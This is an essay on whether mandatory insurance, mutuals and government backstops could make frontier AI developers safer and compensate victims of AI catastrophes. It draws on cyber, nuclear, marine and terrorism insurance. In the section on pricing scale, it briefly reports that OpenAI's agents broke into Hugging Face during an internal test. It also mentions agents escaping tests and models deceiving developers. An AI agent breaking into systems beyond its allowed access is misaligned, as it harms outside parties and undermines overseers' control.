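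Faure and Li add the practical condition that enough cover must already be on sale. If a government requires insurance that nobody will sell, insurers in effect decide which technologies may exist. Weil's reply about unaffordable premiums does not fully answer this. A very high premium may be a sign that a developer is dangerous, but insurers may refuse to quote any price only because they do not understand the technology.

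Catastrophic AI risk does not meet this condition yet. Trout concluded from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the amount insured. He expected the market to fail if the law required much more than $500 million, and recommended that the government push AI companies or insurers to form a new body to provide the cover. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the think tank CSIS warns of a wider withdrawal by insurers. A government that wanted to require at least $2 billion of cover would need to arrange for someone to provide it before the requirement took effect.

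Faure and Li would also accept other proof that firms can pay, such as bank guarantees, bonds, their own reserves or a captive (an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent). BP had no insurance for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill but could still pay for enormous damage. Trout would ban such captives because they would do little to correct the parent's optimism or its wish to win the race.

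They disagree because they want different things from the mandate. Alphabet's own reserves are as good as a policy if the aim is to make sure that victims get paid, but neither its reserves nor its captive insurer helps if the aim is to have an outsider with money at stake check its precautions. Since the largest developers can already pay for any harm that private insurers could cover, a mandate for them makes sense only with something like Trout's ban.

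The two aims also conflict over when an insurer may refuse to pay. Normally it can refuse if the customer broke the terms of the policy, which gives the customer a reason to follow them. Faure and Li want victims to be able to claim directly from the insurer, which would have to pay even if the developer had broken the terms, as already happens with car insurance in Europe. This is fairer to victims, who had no control over what the developer did. To keep its safety conditions effective, the insurer would need a right to recover the money from the developer, and would have to enforce the conditions before an accident by raising the premium or withdrawing cover.

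### The burden on small developers

Compulsory insurance can shut out firms whose work is worth the risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person whose activity has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm. Full cover would cost $10,000. Someone with less than that could not buy it, even if the activity had benefits worth much more. A startup is often in this position, because it has to pay premiums now and may not earn anything for years. At the prices Trout heard from insurers, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford but many startups could not.

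A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell finds that this can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are, because the firm's own money stays at risk. But it would be even harder on small firms. The developer in the example would need $60 billion in assets before it took the precaution, and requiring that much would limit frontier AI development to a few very large companies.

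One remedy is to exempt small developers, as Trout's mandate would, but they are the least able to pay for the harm they cause, so the judgment-proof argument is strongest for them. Requiring them to carry cover may drive some out of business, though evidence from another industry suggests that this can reduce harm. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling in Texas, where environmental results improved after the state made drillers carry financial cover, partly because some of the smallest firms, which were also among the worst polluters, left the business. In AI, it would be better to base the duty on what a model can do than on its developer's size. A small company would then need no cover for a harmless model but a lot for one that could help to make a weapon.

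### Insurance without liability

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If victims have no claim against the developer, or cannot prove one, the insurer has little to lose and so little reason to inspect the developer. Requiring developers to carry insurance would then, by itself, lead to cheap policies and few precautions.

American law exposes insurers to smaller claims than the size of the possible harms would suggest. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that California's 2025 law on frontier AI does not focus on liability for harm and limits financial penalties to $1 million. A bill filed in Illinois in February 2026 would reduce developers' exposure further. The protection would be conditional, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.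 The conditions in the summary of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) include safety protocols and transparency reports, though a developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements. If such a bill passed, requiring insurance for the same harms would achieve very little.

A proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would do the opposite. The institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause, without victims having to prove a defect. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. Such a law would give insurers a large and fairly clear liability to insure, but on its own it would still leave the developer in the example with only $10 billion to lose.

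No major American bill of 2026 appears to require AI developers to carry insurance. As of early August, the enacted laws on AI developers in Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) dealt with safety, transparency and the study of independent verification. The FRONTIER Act would require audits but not insurance, though Weil thinks Congress could add an insurance requirement with a single amendment.

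## Whether insurers can price AI risk and make developers safer

Compulsory insurance would make frontier developers safer only if insurers did more than collect premiums and pay claims. Its supporters expect insurers to reduce harm by pricing risk, monitoring the firms they insure and setting conditions for them, an idea that legal scholars call regulation by insurance. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for it in 2012. In a condensed version, the Cato Institute's *how insurance substitutes regulation*, they argue that government regulators have no special advantage in information and are not paid for performance, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money.

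Trout takes the claim that insurance makes firms safer to mean that they cause less harm than they would uninsured, when only lawsuits, customers and self-interest would restrain them. Being insured makes a firm less careful (moral hazard), but the insurer's efforts to prevent losses make it more careful. Insurance reduces harm only if the second effect is larger.

Suppose an uninsured developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a serious accident. Once insured, it becomes careless, and the chance rises to 1.5 percent. The insurer's inspections then lower it to 1.2 percent, but they would have to bring it below 1 percent to make the developer safer than it was without insurance. Critics of regulation by insurance, including Schwarcz, think most of its success stories are like this, with insurers removing some of the risk that insurance added.

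Insurers have several ways to do this:

- **Deductibles.** The developer pays the first part of any loss itself, so an accident still costs it money.
- **Risk-based premiums.** A careless developer pays more for the same cover.
- **Inspection.** The insurer checks what the developer does, as nuclear insurers do when they visit power plants.
- **Conditions of cover.** The insurer refuses to sell a policy unless the developer takes certain precautions.
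- **Refusal of claims.** The insurer does not pay if the developer broke the terms of the policy, for example through gross negligence.
- **Safety research.** Insurers pay to find better precautions. American car insurers developed crash tests, and later lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

### The argument from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking and other computer failures. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers have tried for more than two decades to make their customers more secure and have largely failed. They expect insurers to do no better with most AI risks, except for visible and frequent harms such as crashes of self-driving cars. Trout (2026) replied to them in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. His employer, the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance.

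Schwarcz and Wolff's first objection is that insurers lack data. For years American companies had to report breaches of personal data but few other cyberattacks, and most did not disclose the attacks they could legally keep private. Attackers also changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. Most AI incidents are equally easy to hide, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI.

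Trout answers that every new risk lacks a history of losses. He thinks data on AI is easier to get than data on nuclear power was, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply and nobody can do that to a reactor. Insurers already know what a copyright lawsuit costs. He accepts that the speed of change is a problem.

His answer works well for ordinary failures, since an insurer can ask a customer-service chatbot ten thousand questions and count the false answers. It is weaker for catastrophes, because a test may show that a model can help with a cyberattack without showing how often people will use it for one or how much damage they will do. Insurers may also be unable to run the test. In a June 2026 analysis cited by CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that insurers could not properly evaluate Anthropic's Mythos model because Anthropic had restricted access to it. If the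 law required developers to buy insurance, insurers could insist on access, at least when no rival offered cover without it.

### Pricing care and pricing scale

Cyber insurers usually assessed customers with a long questionnaire, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether the encryption was set up properly. They therefore based premiums mostly on revenue and industry. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, companies that spent more on security often got no discount, and insurers that wanted to examine customers more closely feared losing them to less demanding rivals.

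Trout replies that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and get data from cloud providers. This is an improvement, but it would be hard to copy for frontier AI, because a scan that can find an unpatched server from outside cannot show whether a developer's agents could escape from a test, or whether the managers in charge would hear about it if they did. To learn that, an insurer would need the same access and scarce experts as an auditor.

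Trout's more interesting reply is that insurers can do some good even if they cannot tell careful developers from careless ones. He separates a firm's care (the precautions it takes) from its activity (how much it does). A driver can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving fewer miles, and an insurer that cannot observe how carefully someone drives can still charge by the mile.

For example, an insurer might charge an AI developer $1 million for every ten million users. If the developer expected its next ten million users to bring in only $800,000 of profit, it would not seek them. The same developer would have no reason to buy a $500,000 safeguard that halved the risk, because its premium would stay the same. Pricing by scale slows a developer down without making its activities safer. Trout thinks the slowdown is still valuable because he believes competition pushes developers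 to release products too quickly and too widely.

Insurers would struggle to find a measure of scale that tracks the danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a premium based on revenue or users would not have risen because of that test. Computing power would be a better measure, especially if it included the developer's internal use, but two experiments that use the same amount can carry very different risks.

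Insurers would also add a large amount to the price to allow for what they don't know about the risk. Trout reports that yearly cyber premiums are typically 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the amount insured. Insurers mentioned 6 to 10 percent to him for catastrophic AI cover, which is at least twelve times as much.

### Which precautions to require

An insurer that cannot set an accurate price can still refuse to cover a developer that lacks basic safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers often do not know which safeguards work. Cyber insurers' claims files may not show what safeguards a company had when it was attacked, partly because the lawyers overseeing the investigation did not want that written down.

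Trout points out that cyber insurers eventually agreed on some requirements, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, also credits nervous insurers with making it standard. Neither author shows how many companies would have adopted it anyway.

Insurers probably cannot reuse their cyber checklists for AI. In an interview reported in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to insurers, says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. She has an interest in insurers believing this, but the claim is plausible because a password check does not stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

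Some AI precautions are uncontroversial enough to require of developers now, such as limiting what their agents can reach, keeping records of what the agents do and protecting model weights from theft. Insurers could enforce these even if experts never agreed on how to stop a model from deceiving its developer. Insurers would improve on a regulator only if they checked compliance more often or updated the requirements faster.

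### Losses that arrive together

Insurance normally works because only a few customers have an accident in any one year. But a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Cyber insurers faced a similar danger from shared software and cloud services, which made them cautious about how much cover they sold, according to Schwarcz and Wolff.

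Trout agrees that spreading such losses among customers does not work well, but he argues that an insurer with a lot to lose from a single disaster has the strongest reason to prevent it. Such an insurer cannot wait for claims to accumulate and then adjust its prices, so it has to study how the disaster might happen and inspect the firms that could cause it. This is the best part of his case, but he also concedes that insurers left to themselves will exclude catastrophes. The argument therefore supports creating a specialised insurer, such as a mutual owned by the developers, but gives little reason to rely on existing ones.

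Insurers also can't price a danger they haven't thought of. Trout notes that life insurers had planned for epidemics and came through the coronavirus pandemic fairly well, while business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge until the attacks of September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers do reasonably well once they recognise a risk, even a very uncertain one, and he recommends exercises in which they work through possible AI disasters. Researchers have already described many such disasters, which should help, though insurers could still miss an important one.

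### Lawyers instead of precautions

A liability insurer can cut its costs by preventing accidents or by making accidents harder to sue over. After a cyberattack, insurers often supply a lawyer who runs the investigation to keep its findings out of later lawsuits. Trout accepts that these lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. This may save the insurer money, but it means the company learns less about how to prevent the next attack.

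This objection is especially serious for AI because developers already hold much of the evidence. Compulsory insurance could leave the public knowing less than before if insurers tell developers to write less down or to route their safety reviews through lawyers.

Trout's remedy is to require disclosure and to make developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of fault. If victims do not have to prove carelessness, a developer gains much less by hiding evidence of it. Trout also notes that in negligence cases, courts usually compare a firm with common practice in its industry. A single insurer covering every developer might therefore prefer common practice to stay undemanding, because higher standards would expose its customers to more claims. Strict liability would remove that incentive, but a developer could still try to hide whether its model caused the harm at all. Trout's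 critics Schwarcz and Wolff largely agree with him on disclosure, and also want governments to make AI companies report risks and incidents.

### What the historical evidence supports

Supporters of regulation by insurance often cite cases in which accidents fell after insurers got involved. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist (the last two founded AIUC) say that American car insurers' crash tests and lobbying contributed to a 90 percent fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But deaths per mile had already fallen by roughly three-quarters from their early-1920s level when insurers set up their crash-testing institute in 1959. The insurers may well have saved many lives, but the 90 percent figure is almost no help in estimating how many.

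Workers' compensation is a more relevant example, because it combined clear liability with insurance. In the 1910s most American states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Trout writes that insurers then put inspectors and engineers to work, and that injury rates fell by 50 percent between 1926 and 1945. But this period began about a decade after most of the laws passed, and machinery, management and the mix of jobs all changed during it. Studies comparing states that changed their laws at different times provide better evidence, but their results conflict. James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell after the change, while Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose. Even a clear fall would not show how much was due to insurers' work and how much to making employers pay.

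Trout's most striking evidence about pricing comes from nuclear power. In 1975 the Rasmussen Report, commissioned by the US government, estimated that serious damage to a reactor's core would occur about once every 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A 1981 study used insurers' premiums to infer that they expected it about once every 400. Trout cites a 1992 Nuclear Regulatory Commission review of actual accidents as showing that the insurers' estimate was closer.

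This suggests that people with money at stake can be more realistic than official experts, but there are three reasons for caution. First, a premium covers expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty as well as expected losses, so a high premium does not prove that the insurer expected frequent accidents. Second, the study appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident, and any premiums set after it would partly reflect hindsight. Third, the world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years with five meltdowns, counting only those at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times rarer than the insurers' figure and five times more common than the official one. Reactors became safer in the meantime, so this is not a fair test of either estimate, but it makes the insurers' foresight look less remarkable.

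Insurers could price nuclear risk accurately without making reactors safer. Trout credits them with a good part of the large fall in serious incidents at American plants. But after Three Mile Island the government also tightened its rules and the industry created its own inspection body, so it is hard to say how much the insurers added. The insurers' ratings of individual plants agree fairly well with those of the regulator and the industry body, which shows that specialist insurers can tell better plants from worse ones. Cyber insurers mostly could not make the same distinction among their own clients.

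Both sides also cite the history of cyber premiums. A wave of ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff take this as evidence that insurers could not predict a changing threat. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. He notes that insurers had coped well with earlier shocks. The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of that year's premiums in claims. The payout rate also returned to normal after the ransomware wave.

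If the surge began in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the pandemic cannot explain all of it. Trout's figures show that cyber insurance is usually profitable, but this is partly because insurers excluded catastrophes and limited what they would pay. An insurer can make steady profits while its customers suffer as many attacks as ever. Without a comparison between insured companies and similar uninsured ones, profits and premium rises cannot settle whether insurance made anyone more secure.

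Studies with better comparisons give mixed results, and Trout's own article lists several that count against regulation by insurance:

| Type of insurance | What researchers found | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Car insurance | Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states over time and found that wider cover led to more road deaths | Good evidence that moral hazard can outweigh insurers' efforts |
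| Monitored car insurance | Drivers who let their insurer track them became 30 percent safer | Good evidence for monitoring, though only among drivers who volunteered |
| Fuel storage tanks | Haitao Yin and colleagues found that leaks fell by more than 20 percent when private insurance replaced a state fund | Good evidence for risk-based premiums, compared with cover that ignored risk |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers often did little to prevent corporate misconduct | Evidence that insurers neglected to monitor, but not a measure of harm |
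| Employment claims | Shauhin Talesh found that insurers mostly coached employers to avoid lawsuits | Evidence that insurers may reduce liability without reducing harm |

The favourable results for monitored drivers and storage tanks compare one kind of insurance with another. They show that insurers who monitor customers or charge by risk do better than insurers who don't, but supporters of a mandate need evidence that having insurance is safer than having none. The study of Texas oil and gas drillers comes closer to making that comparison, but part of the improvement it found came from firms leaving the business. Trout argues that insurance works better for rare disasters than for frequent small accidents, and the pollution studies he cites mostly fit that pattern. Even so, nobody has good evidence that insurance has made a new and fast-changing technology safer.

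### Insurers that exclude AI and insurers that sell cover

In late 2026 many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk altogether. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers filed during the year to exclude AI losses from their policies, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG are among those that filed. W.R. Berkley's wording is the broadest. It would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an unproven accusation that AI was involved might be enough to void the cover.

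Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers adopt, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. In July it confirmed that it was drafting another for AI agents. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August, and no replacement product on the state-approved market. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, wrote in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional error policies, and that most customers had not checked for them.

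A filing permits an insurer to exclude AI, but the insurer might not do so. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most policies still neither mention AI nor exclude it. American courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour, so many companies probably have AI cover that their insurers never priced. Insurers do not inspect or charge for a risk they have not noticed, so this cover creates moral hazard without any of the benefits of regulation by insurance.

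Riedenstein argues that exclusions may help safety by accident, since companies that bear AI losses themselves will demand safer products. This fits Trout's model, because a company without cover has no moral hazard. But the pressure falls mostly on AI developers' customers. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the previous twelve months' fees, except for intellectual property claims, and that other developers have similar terms. A hospital that loses its AI cover can supervise a model more closely or stop using it, but can't retrain it.

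A small group of insurers and startups does sell AI cover. The details below come from CSIS.

| Seller | What it covers | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than promised | Insurer and customer agree an accuracy or error rate in advance |
| Armilla AI | Errors, invented answers and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer, with backing from Lloyd's of London insurers |
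| AIUC | AI products such as those of the voice company ElevenLabs | Up to $50 million per customer |
| Testudo | Lawsuits against companies that use generative AI | For medium-sized and large companies |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, misuse of others' content and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or run their own generative models |
| CFC | AI risks, written explicitly into seven existing kinds of policy | Introduced in June 2026 |

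These sellers have no common safety standard. Munich Re evaluates the particular system, and AIUC is developing its own standards and audits. The insurer Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern their AI, which is better than asking nothing, but similar questionnaires worked badly in cyber insurance. Munich Re's approach is the most convincing, since an agreed error rate is easy to measure and the insurer pays if its evaluation was wrong. This approach suits a tool that screens mortgage applications, but not a model that might help someone make a weapon, because nobody can agree on an acceptable rate for that harm and wait for it to occur in order to measure it.

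### What frontier developers can buy

The largest developers need far more cover than these companies sell. OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, and Kalinich said then that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for frontier model developers. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 IPO filing that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

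Ordinary business insurance may not cover damage by AI agents. CSIS describes a review, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, that advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the definition covers only employees and contractors, the insurer might refuse to pay for damage by an agent that acted on its own.

Anthropic could survive a $300 million loss without insurance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had about $131 billion on hand, so the loss would take less than a quarter of 1 percent of its money. Much of that money was already committed, because Anthropic had agreed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, but it could still pay for any accident that insurers now cover. It could also easily turn down a policy whose conditions it disliked.

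An insurer would have more influence if the law required a policy and the amount at stake justified a permanent team of specialists. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give much more attention to policies above about $100 million, so even OpenAI's reported cover might justify serious inspection. The $2 billion minimum he proposes would justify much more inspection, but it is nearly seven times OpenAI's reported cover and forty times the most that AIUC sells to one customer.

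## Pools, mutuals and government backstops for the largest losses

A $2 billion policy for a frontier developer would need money from several sources, because no single insurer seems willing to risk that much on one AI company. People call many such arrangements pools, but they differ in who pays, when they pay and how much incentive each developer still has to be careful.

### Five ways to share a loss

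| Arrangement | Who pays | When | Incentive for care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual, an insurer that the developers own | The developers | In advance, with extra contributions after a large claim | Weaker for a developer on its own, but the other owners lose money if it is careless, and can set conditions |
| Joint underwriting association, a group of insurers that sell cover together, sometimes because a government makes them | Developers pay premiums, and the insurers pay claims | Premiums in advance, claims afterwards | Depends on how well the insurers inspect and price |
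| Shared residual liability | The other developers pay what the responsible one cannot | After a disaster | Unchanged for the responsible developer if it must first pay all it can; its rivals gain a reason to watch it |
| Compensation fund fed by a levy | Every firm in the industry, usually in proportion to its output | In advance | None from the levy itself, because careful and careless firms pay the same rate |
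| State backstop | Taxpayers, above a set amount | After a disaster | Weaker, unless the government charges for the promise according to risk |

Trout prefers a mutual, and notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers reducing harm involved one. A mutual returns any surplus to its members, so it does not profit from high premiums. Its members know the business, so one of them can less easily hide a problem. But firms may form mutuals mainly when they are already careful and trust one another, so these cases do not prove that a mutual would make careless firms careful.

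A mutual of five developers would also spread losses poorly. If one had a $2 billion claim, the five would in effect pay it themselves, unless the mutual had bought reinsurance (insurance for insurers). The mutual's main value would be to give competitors a financial reason to check on one another and an insurer through which to do it. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) expect a mutual to enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research.

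### The American nuclear scheme

The United States already combines several of these arrangements for nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when most people in the debate thought that companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. The current figures come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (the NRC is the federal nuclear regulator) and from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). If an accident harms the public, the money comes from three places in turn:

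1. **Private insurance.** Reactor owners must buy $500 million of liability cover for each site. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, which *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* describes as a joint underwriting association of 22 insurers. The average site paid about $1.5 million for its cover in 2025.
2. **Charges on every reactor.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A surcharge of up to 5 percent can raise this to $165.9 million. The owners pay these charges only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year.
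3. **Congress.** The law caps the industry's liability for one accident at the total of the first two layers, about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything above that, and the Act does not say where the money would come from.

In return for the cap, the owners accept all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. Victims would not have to work out whether to sue the plant's owner or the maker of a faulty valve. Ordinary insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents, so other insurers don't have to guess at their exposure. The owners must also carry at least $1.06 billion of cover for cleaning up each site, bought from a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

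Only the private insurance has ever paid a claim. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and over the following decades they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This is good evidence that a prepared insurer can help victims quickly, but it doesn't show that 95 charges would arrive on time after a much larger accident.

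The charges also do little to reward care. An owner whose reactor melts down pays the same $165.9 million towards the victims' losses as the owner of a faultless reactor. Reactor owners have other reasons to be careful, since a meltdown would destroy an expensive plant and both the regulator and the insurers inspect them. A similar scheme for AI would need to create such incentives too, because a developer whose model causes a disaster may still have a valuable model.

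### A $20 billion loss, with 95 reactors and with five developers

Suppose an accident at a single reactor does $20 billion of damage to the public. The insurers pay $0.5 billion and the reactor owners pay about $15.8 billion, which takes nearly seven years because of the yearly limit. The remaining $3.7 billion is up to Congress.

Now suppose one of five AI developers causes the same loss. The developer has a $500 million policy and can pay another $8 billion itself. The table shows who would pay under different rules, in billions of dollars, with shared charges divided equally for simplicity.

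| Rules | Insurers | Responsible firm | Rest of the industry | Left unpaid or for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear scheme, 95 reactors | 0.5 | 0.17 | 15.6 | 3.7 |
| The same charges on five developers | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 18.7 |
| Charges on five developers, raised to cover the whole loss | 0.5 | 3.9 | 15.6 | 0 |
| Ordinary liability with no sharing | 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 11.5 |
| Shared residual liability | 0.5 | 8 | 11.5 | 0 |
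| A compulsory $2 billion policy with no sharing above it | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

The nuclear scheme raises so much money because it has many members, whereas frontier AI has few developers. Five developers would each have to pay $3.9 billion to cover the whole loss. That is about 3 percent of what Anthropic reportedly had on hand in October 2026, so the richest developers could afford it in a normal year. But investors might abandon the whole industry after an AI disaster, and a developer that depended on them could run out of money just when it had to pay. A government could reduce this danger by making developers set aside some of the money in advance.

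Equal charges also cut the responsible developer's bill from $8 billion to $3.9 billion, which gives it less reason to be careful than it would have without a pool. Shared residual liability raises just as much for victims and doesn't reduce that developer's bill.

### Making developers pay for their rivals' disasters

Friedman proposed shared residual liability for AI, modelled on the state associations that make solvent insurers pay the claims of bankrupt ones. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula would estimate from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

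In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion would not spend $300 million a year to halve its 1 percent chance of doing $100 billion of damage, because the precaution would save it only $50 million a year. Under Friedman's rule the developer would still save only $50 million, because its rivals would pay the other $90 billion. But the rivals would together save $450 million a year. They would have good reason to press the developer to take the precaution, and could even pay for it themselves and come out ahead.

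This only works if the rivals have enough money, know about the danger and can do something about it. Friedman expects them to negotiate safety agreements with outside audits, share tools for controlling AI systems, and perhaps form a mutual. He thinks such cooperation would probably survive a challenge under competition law, though he would add an explicit exemption to be sure. He answers the objection that rivals will not cooperate by noting that many of the largest American law firms jointly own mutual insurers although they compete for clients. But law firms do not have to show each other anything as valuable as a developer's training methods. Independent auditors could inspect each developer and tell the others only what they needed to know.

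Friedman's formula has the same weakness as insurance priced by scale, since a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one of equal size. Audit results would be a better basis for setting payments once auditors can produce comparable results.

Sharing losses could also make a developer careless if it expected its rivals to rescue it. The simplest safeguard is to make the responsible developer pay everything it can before anyone else pays. Friedman is not sure this is always wise, because bankruptcy could interrupt important safety work or send the company's staff and technology to a less scrupulous owner. He suggests alternatives, such as having the developer pay up to a fixed threshold and treating its rivals' payments beyond that as loans. The loans look like the better compromise, since the developer would survive but still owe the money.

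### Trout's broad and narrow mandates

Shared residual liability takes effect only after a disaster. Trout wants an insurer to examine developers beforehand, and he compares two ways to write a law requiring this.

Under the broad, shallow version, many developers and businesses that use AI would have to insure against many kinds of harm, with limits of about $100 million. Trout does not expect a shortage of cover. Several specialist insurers would compete, and they would probably price low to win customers and collect claims data, then adjust prices after losses. Even if the law barred them from excluding catastrophes, catastrophe risk would be a small part of a large portfolio, and few insurers would assign anyone to study it full-time. The largest developers would buy cover from their own captive insurers and avoid outside scrutiny.

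Trout favours the narrow, deep version, a $2 billion insurance mandate for frontier developers. Developers could not use captive insurers, and the insurer would need a strong financial rating. Policies could not exclude a list of catastrophes, including biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure and large-scale accidents involving AI agents.

The narrow version is better for preventing disasters, because an insurer with $2 billion at stake on each customer has to study the danger in advance. It does nothing for someone who loses a job or a house because of a faulty AI system. A government that wanted to address both kinds of harm could pass the narrow version along with a permissive mandate for everyday harms.

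Cover for the narrow version is much harder to find. At the rates insurers quoted to Trout, 6 to 10 percent a year, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year. The leading developers can pay that, but Trout expects that insurers won't supply enough cover if the law requires much more than $500 million.

Trout would therefore offer developers the chance to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a joint underwriting association if the developers declined. Developers should prefer the mutual because it would cost them less. The threat is credible, since the government pushed insurers into covering nuclear power in much the same way. If 22 insurers shared a $2 billion policy equally, each could lose about $91 million, which a large insurer could survive. The loss would be much greater if one flaw led to claims from all five developers at once.

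Either body would probably be the only seller of cover that developers needed to operate, which would give it great power. CSIS describes how the United States and its allies used such power over shipping in 2012. They cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports plummeted because nearly all major oil ports turn away uninsured ships. An AI mutual could use the same power to stop a reckless developer, but its owners could also use it to keep out a new competitor, so the government would need to control the rules for joining.

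### Ships, terrorism and oil spills

Shipowners have run mutuals for accidents at sea since 1855. Twelve of these clubs now cover more than 90 percent of the world's large commercial ships, according to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026). A club pays ordinary claims itself and shares the part of any claim above $10 million with the other clubs. Together they buy reinsurance up to $3.1 billion, and for anything larger they can call on their members for a total of about $9 billion. A club can charge a shipowner who neglects safety a higher contribution or refuse them cover.

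Afroze proposes compulsory AI pools on this model for finance, health care and employment. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, the pools together would share the next $450 million, and reinsurance would cover losses above that. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover money from any member that had broken its rules.

This could work well for separate errors at separate companies. It is less suitable for a flaw in a model that banks, hospitals and employers all use, because every pool would need help at the same time. A storm, by contrast, rarely damages most of the world's ships at once, and even marine insurers withdraw cover when a danger becomes too widespread. CSIS notes that shipowners lost their war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran.

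Terrorism is closer to AI catastrophe, because one event can cause enormous losses and insurers have little past data. Affordable cover disappeared after the September 2001 attacks. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing the largest losses. Under its 2019 renewal, each insurer first pays losses equal to 20 percent of its yearly premiums on the relevant policies. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest, up to an overall limit of $100 billion a year, and can recover some of this later through a surcharge on policyholders.

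The government also requires insurers to estimate what hypothetical attacks would cost them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) recommends the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. It would be cheap and could begin before anyone agreed on a mandate or a backstop. The estimates would be rough, but they would show which disasters insurers had not considered.

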